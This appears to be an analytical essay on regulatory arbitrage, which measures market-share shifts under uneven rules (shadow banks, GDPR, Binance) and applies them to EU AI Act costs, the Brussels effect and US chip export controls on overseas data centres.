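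Pressure on a government can work within months. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the bureau announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new president had taken office in between, so the protests may not have been decisive.

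We can see the other two forms in market shares. As with steelmaking and hybrid corn, we can compare the shifts by converting each into a change in log-odds per year.

### Mortgages after the financial crisis

Shadow banks lend money but don't take deposits, so they escape many of the rules that apply to banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) examines their growth in American home loans. Shadow banks' share of new mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to about 50% in 2015, so the log-odds of traditional banks' share fell from 0.85 to 0, or by 0.11 a year.

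Arbitrage was only part of the reason shadow banks grew. After the crisis, banks faced higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over earlier loans and, for some lenders, a tougher supervisor. Banks lent less in the parts of the country where these burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In Buchak and colleagues' model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

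Regulation alone would then have raised the shadow banks' share by about 12 points, to 42%, an increase of 0.07 a year in log-odds. At that rate, regulated lenders would take about 33 years to fall from half of the market to a tenth.

Price explains only part of shadow banks' gains, so the cost gap is hard to state as a price. Online lenders charged about 0.15 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, and seem to have attracted borrowers through convenience. Banks lost much of their share by withdrawing from loans that the new rules had made unattractive. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses a whole category of customers loses them however low its prices are.

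### Polluting industry

Environmental rules for heavy industry have differed between countries for decades, so if strict rules drove production abroad quickly, the effect should show up there. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms build plants, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

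*Asymmetric Industrial Energy Prices and International Trade* (2015), an earlier paper by the same two economists, gives one of the few estimates with a clear cost gap. When the difference in energy prices between two countries' industries grew by 10%, imports rose by only 0.2% on average. That is a one-time change of about 0.002 in the log-odds of the home producers' share.

Evidence from the EU's carbon market is similar. The market makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* estimates that the market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012. The effect on firms' economic results was either insignificant or positive. However, governments gave industry most of its permits free in those years, so the results don't show what would happen if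 firms had to pay for all of them.

A steelworks lasts for decades and is expensive to move. Its owners may respond to strict rules by building the next one abroad, which studies that cover only a few years would mostly miss. AI training is more mobile than steelmaking. It uses a lot of electricity, but a developer can send the finished model anywhere at almost no cost, and the chips become outdated within a few years, so developers often get to choose a new location.

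### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and to have a lawful basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

Investors became less willing to fund European start-ups. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly EU deals fell 26% relative to American ones. The fall was 31% for businesses that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

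A 26% relative fall lowers the EU's log-odds by 0.30 within a year, almost three times the annual rate in mortgages. But the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so it looks more like a single drop than a continuing decline. The fall also accounts for only a small part of Europe's shortfall, since venture investment over the past decade has averaged about 0.2% of output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, a log difference of 1.25.

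Foreign investors pulled back most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that deals led by US investors fell by about 21%. The estimated 13% fall for EU investors was not statistically significant. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend on data with those that don't, and found a 19% relative decline in funding rounds that included US investors but no European ones.

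These results show where investors put money, not whether start-ups moved. Jia and colleagues suggest that promising European firms may eventually leave to find better financing, but their data end in 2019. The comparison with the United States may also exaggerate Europe's loss. When an investor backs an American firm instead of a European one, the European total falls and the American total rises, so the ratio falls by more than the number of European deals does.

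In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They report that more than a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had probably removed many of the missing apps. The company was clearing out old and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten-year history. On a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps before the law took effect and another tenth afterwards.

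Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The survey is evidence that the effect is real, but it is a poor measure of its size because it missed developers who had already quit.

The GDPR applies to any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever it has its headquarters, so an app developer could escape the law only by no longer serving Europeans, not by moving to another country. The exits would therefore not be arbitrage, even if the law caused all of them.

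### Binance and its licensed rivals

Cryptocurrency exchanges can operate from almost anywhere, and their customers can move money between them within minutes. Binance, founded in 2017, quickly became the largest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the exchange served Americans without registering in the United States or running an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Until August 2021, users could open an account with only an email address. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, knew that identity checks would put off some customers.

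In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate US exchange for them. It then helped its most valuable American customers stay on the main exchange. Employees called some of them and encouraged them to provide information suggesting that they lived outside the US.

Binance grew much faster than Coinbase, its largest US-licensed rival. *Binance Led in Market Share in 2022* (Ledesma, 2023) reports that Binance's share of trading on 11 leading exchanges rose from 48.7% to 66.7% during 2022, while Coinbase's fell from 10.1% to 8.2%. Coinbase's share of the two companies' combined trading therefore fell from 17% to 11%, a change of −0.52 in log-odds.

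Weaker rules probably explain little of that year's change. Binance stopped charging fees on Bitcoin trades in June 2022, and a major rival, FTX, collapsed in November. Binance also gained share in every quarter despite tightening its identity checks. From May 2022, existing customers who had not identified themselves could no longer trade. Lax checks may have mattered more in its early years, when it was building the large pool of traders that makes an exchange attractive.

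Binance's share then fell even faster. *Binance's Market Share of Crypto Trading Tumbled to 30% in 2023* (2023) puts it at 55% at the start of the year and 30.1% in early December, a fall of 1.04 in log-odds in about eleven months. Most of the fall came before Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November, so the penalty can't have caused that part. Customers may have left because regulators had already brought charges that year, or because Binance had brought back fees on most Bitcoin trades in March.

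Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the more than $1.6 billion in profit it had made from American users between 2017 and 2022. A company that expects a penalty 2.7 times its profit from breaking the rules still gains on average if the chance of punishment is below 37%. This leaves out the value of the growth those customers brought and the benefit of earning the money years before paying the penalty.

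The customers who left did not clearly move to licensed firms. Lee's *Market Share of Centralized Crypto Exchanges, by Trading Volume* puts Binance at 39.2% of trading on the ten largest exchanges in 2025 and Coinbase at 6.1%. These figures come from a different data set, so they aren't closely comparable with the earlier ones, but they show no large shift to Coinbase. The exchange MEXC nearly doubled its trading that year by charging no fees. When a government penalizes one less-constrained company, its customers may move to another.

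### How the cases compare

The table gives the change in log-odds for the actor named in the first column.

| Actor losing share | Cost gap | Shift in share | Time | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, against shadow banks | Heavier regulation, with no clear price gap | 70% to 50% of new mortgages | 8 years | −0.11, of which about −0.07 from regulation |
| Industry with dearer energy | 10% wider gap in energy prices | Imports up 0.2% | Once | −0.002, once |
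| EU start-ups, against American ones | Cost and uncertainty of GDPR | 26% fewer deals, relative to the US | 1 year | −0.30, mostly once |
| Coinbase, against Binance | Licences and identity checks, then also fees | 17% to 11% of the pair's trading | 1 year | −0.52, probably little of it from rules |
| Binance, against other exchanges | Legal charges and the return of fees | 55% to 30% of all trading | 11 months | −1.1 |

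Activity moves fastest where moving is easy. An investor only has to choose a different start-up, and a trader only has to open another account. But the two fastest shifts also have the most other explanations. The mortgage figure is the best guide to how much activity rules alone can move over several years, because Buchak and colleagues could compare places where the same rules burdened banks to different degrees.

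### What the EU's AI law costs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs equal 5–9% of the system's price. The customer would also spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight where a use required it.

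If the elasticity of substitution were 5, a firm that charged 5–9% more than an otherwise equal rival would earn 71–82% of that rival's revenue. But a rival that sells the same kind of system in the EU has to comply too, so the firm would lose revenue to its rival only if it also complied outside the EU and the rival did not.

The cost is a larger share of revenue for small companies. In a study for the Commission's assessment, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost is 10–17% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million, and under 0.02% for one that takes in €2 billion.

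Critics estimated a much higher total. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, estimated in 2021 that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers involved in the Commission's study replied that the highest costs apply only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements, and that most AI systems are not high-risk.

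All these estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Leading developers already do much of this under their own safety policies, so the extra cost is probably a small share of their revenue. The share could be larger for a developer that had not been doing this work.

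Companies have tried to weaken or postpone the Act. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Such postponements penalize caution, because a firm that prepared for the first deadline has paid for up to 16 months of compliance that competitors avoided by waiting.

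### Late products and early turbines

Some companies have responded to European rules by delaying or withholding products there. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In 2024, Meta cited unpredictable regulation as its reason for not offering European users Llama models that could handle images as well as text.

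None of these companies moved its work to escape the rules. Europeans got some products late, but they could use rival products in the meantime. They would lose more if the same delay recurred with every model, or if every leading developer held back its best one.

Elon Musk's company xAI gained time by building before it had permission. In 2024 it began running gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without air pollution permits. It argued that turbines in place for less than a year didn't need permits, but environmental groups disputed this. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

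If a developer that doubles its computing power every year stopped growing for a year while it waited for permits, the log-odds of its share would fall by 0.69. A shift of that size from banks to shadow banks took more than six years. For xAI, 0.69 is an upper limit, because the company could have used more grid power or built elsewhere while it waited. Even so, it shows why a fast-growing company might risk a fine to avoid a delay. Much of the harm fell on people who lived near the turbines and breathed the exhaust.

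### Chinese developers and overseas chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported on 6 November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. At the time, US law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers.

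Thirteen days later, a new rule took effect that was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Companies had been able to do this for about four years. The announcement gives no figure for how much computing Chinese companies had rented, so we can't calculate how far their share shifted.

The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use controlled chips. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone supplying the chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Europe.

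The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single data centre. A developer could still rent small numbers of chips at many separate sites, but it would struggle to use them for a single large training run.

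BIS also tried to block the next move by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects to make major releases at most half as often without any overseas computing. If releases came half as often and each still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's growth rate would halve. Suppose Moonshot and a rival of the same size had both been doubling every year, and the rival continued to do so. The log-odds of Moonshot's share would then fall by 0.35 a year, and its share of their combined total would drop from 50% to 26% in three years.

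Copying would limit the fall in its share, which would settle at about 41% with a catch-up rate of 1 a year, though the United States is also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. The forecast may also be too pessimistic, because a developer with fewer chips could make larger improvements in each release or train more efficiently, and some data centres may get licences.

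### When strict rules spread instead

Strict rules in a large market can also spread to other places. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. Companies may apply the EU's rules to their products everywhere because one version is cheaper than two, and other governments may copy the rules. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies clean transport, describes this copying in vehicle emission standards, which other markets adopt later (ICCT 2017).

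The GDPR may have had both effects. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after it took effect, although part of this continued an earlier trend. Developers evidently responded to the law even though Europe supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue in 2018. By 2022, governments in the United States, Japan and Australia had adopted or were considering similar laws.

This example shows when a company would apply a strict rule everywhere. Suppose the company takes in $1 billion a year, keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and spends 5% of its revenue in each market where it follows the rule on compliance. It can comply everywhere, make a separate version of its product for the strict market, or leave that market and lose the profit it earned there. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice.

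| Strict market's part of revenue | Comply everywhere | Two versions, if the second costs $20 million | Two versions, if it costs $40 million | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $25 million | $45 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $30 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 40% | $50 million | $40 million | $60 million | $80 million |

A market that supplies 10% of revenue is too small, and the company leaves. At 20%, it makes two versions if the second is cheap and leaves if it isn't. At 40%, it stays either way, and if a second version is expensive, it follows the strict rule everywhere. In general, complying everywhere is better than leaving if

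strict market's part of revenue > cost of compliance ÷ profit margin

Here the threshold is 5% ÷ 20%, or 25%. It is far lower for the cheapest safety measures: if filters cost 0.5% of revenue, it is worth complying for a market that supplies 2.5% of revenue. But a developer can easily switch filters off for customers in other countries, so a rule that requires them may have no effect abroad. Training a second model is much more expensive, so rules about how developers train their models are more likely to spread than rules about what a finished product may do. This does not apply if developers delay their launch in the strictest market, as Google did with Bard.

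Whether a strict rule spreads or drives activity away also depends on whom it binds. If it binds only sellers located in the country, they can escape it by moving, and foreign rivals can undercut them. Sellers gain nothing by moving if the rule binds everyone who sells in the country. US officials applied this second kind of rule to Binance, but it took them six years, partly because the company hid its American customers.

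A rule that applies at the point of sale also misses some of the most dangerous uses of AI, because a developer that keeps its best model for its own research doesn't sell it. A government can regulate the laboratory or data centre instead, but the developer may then build the next one in another country. The November chip rule covers data centres abroad because their owners need chips that the United States controls, and few other governments control anything that AI developers need as badly.
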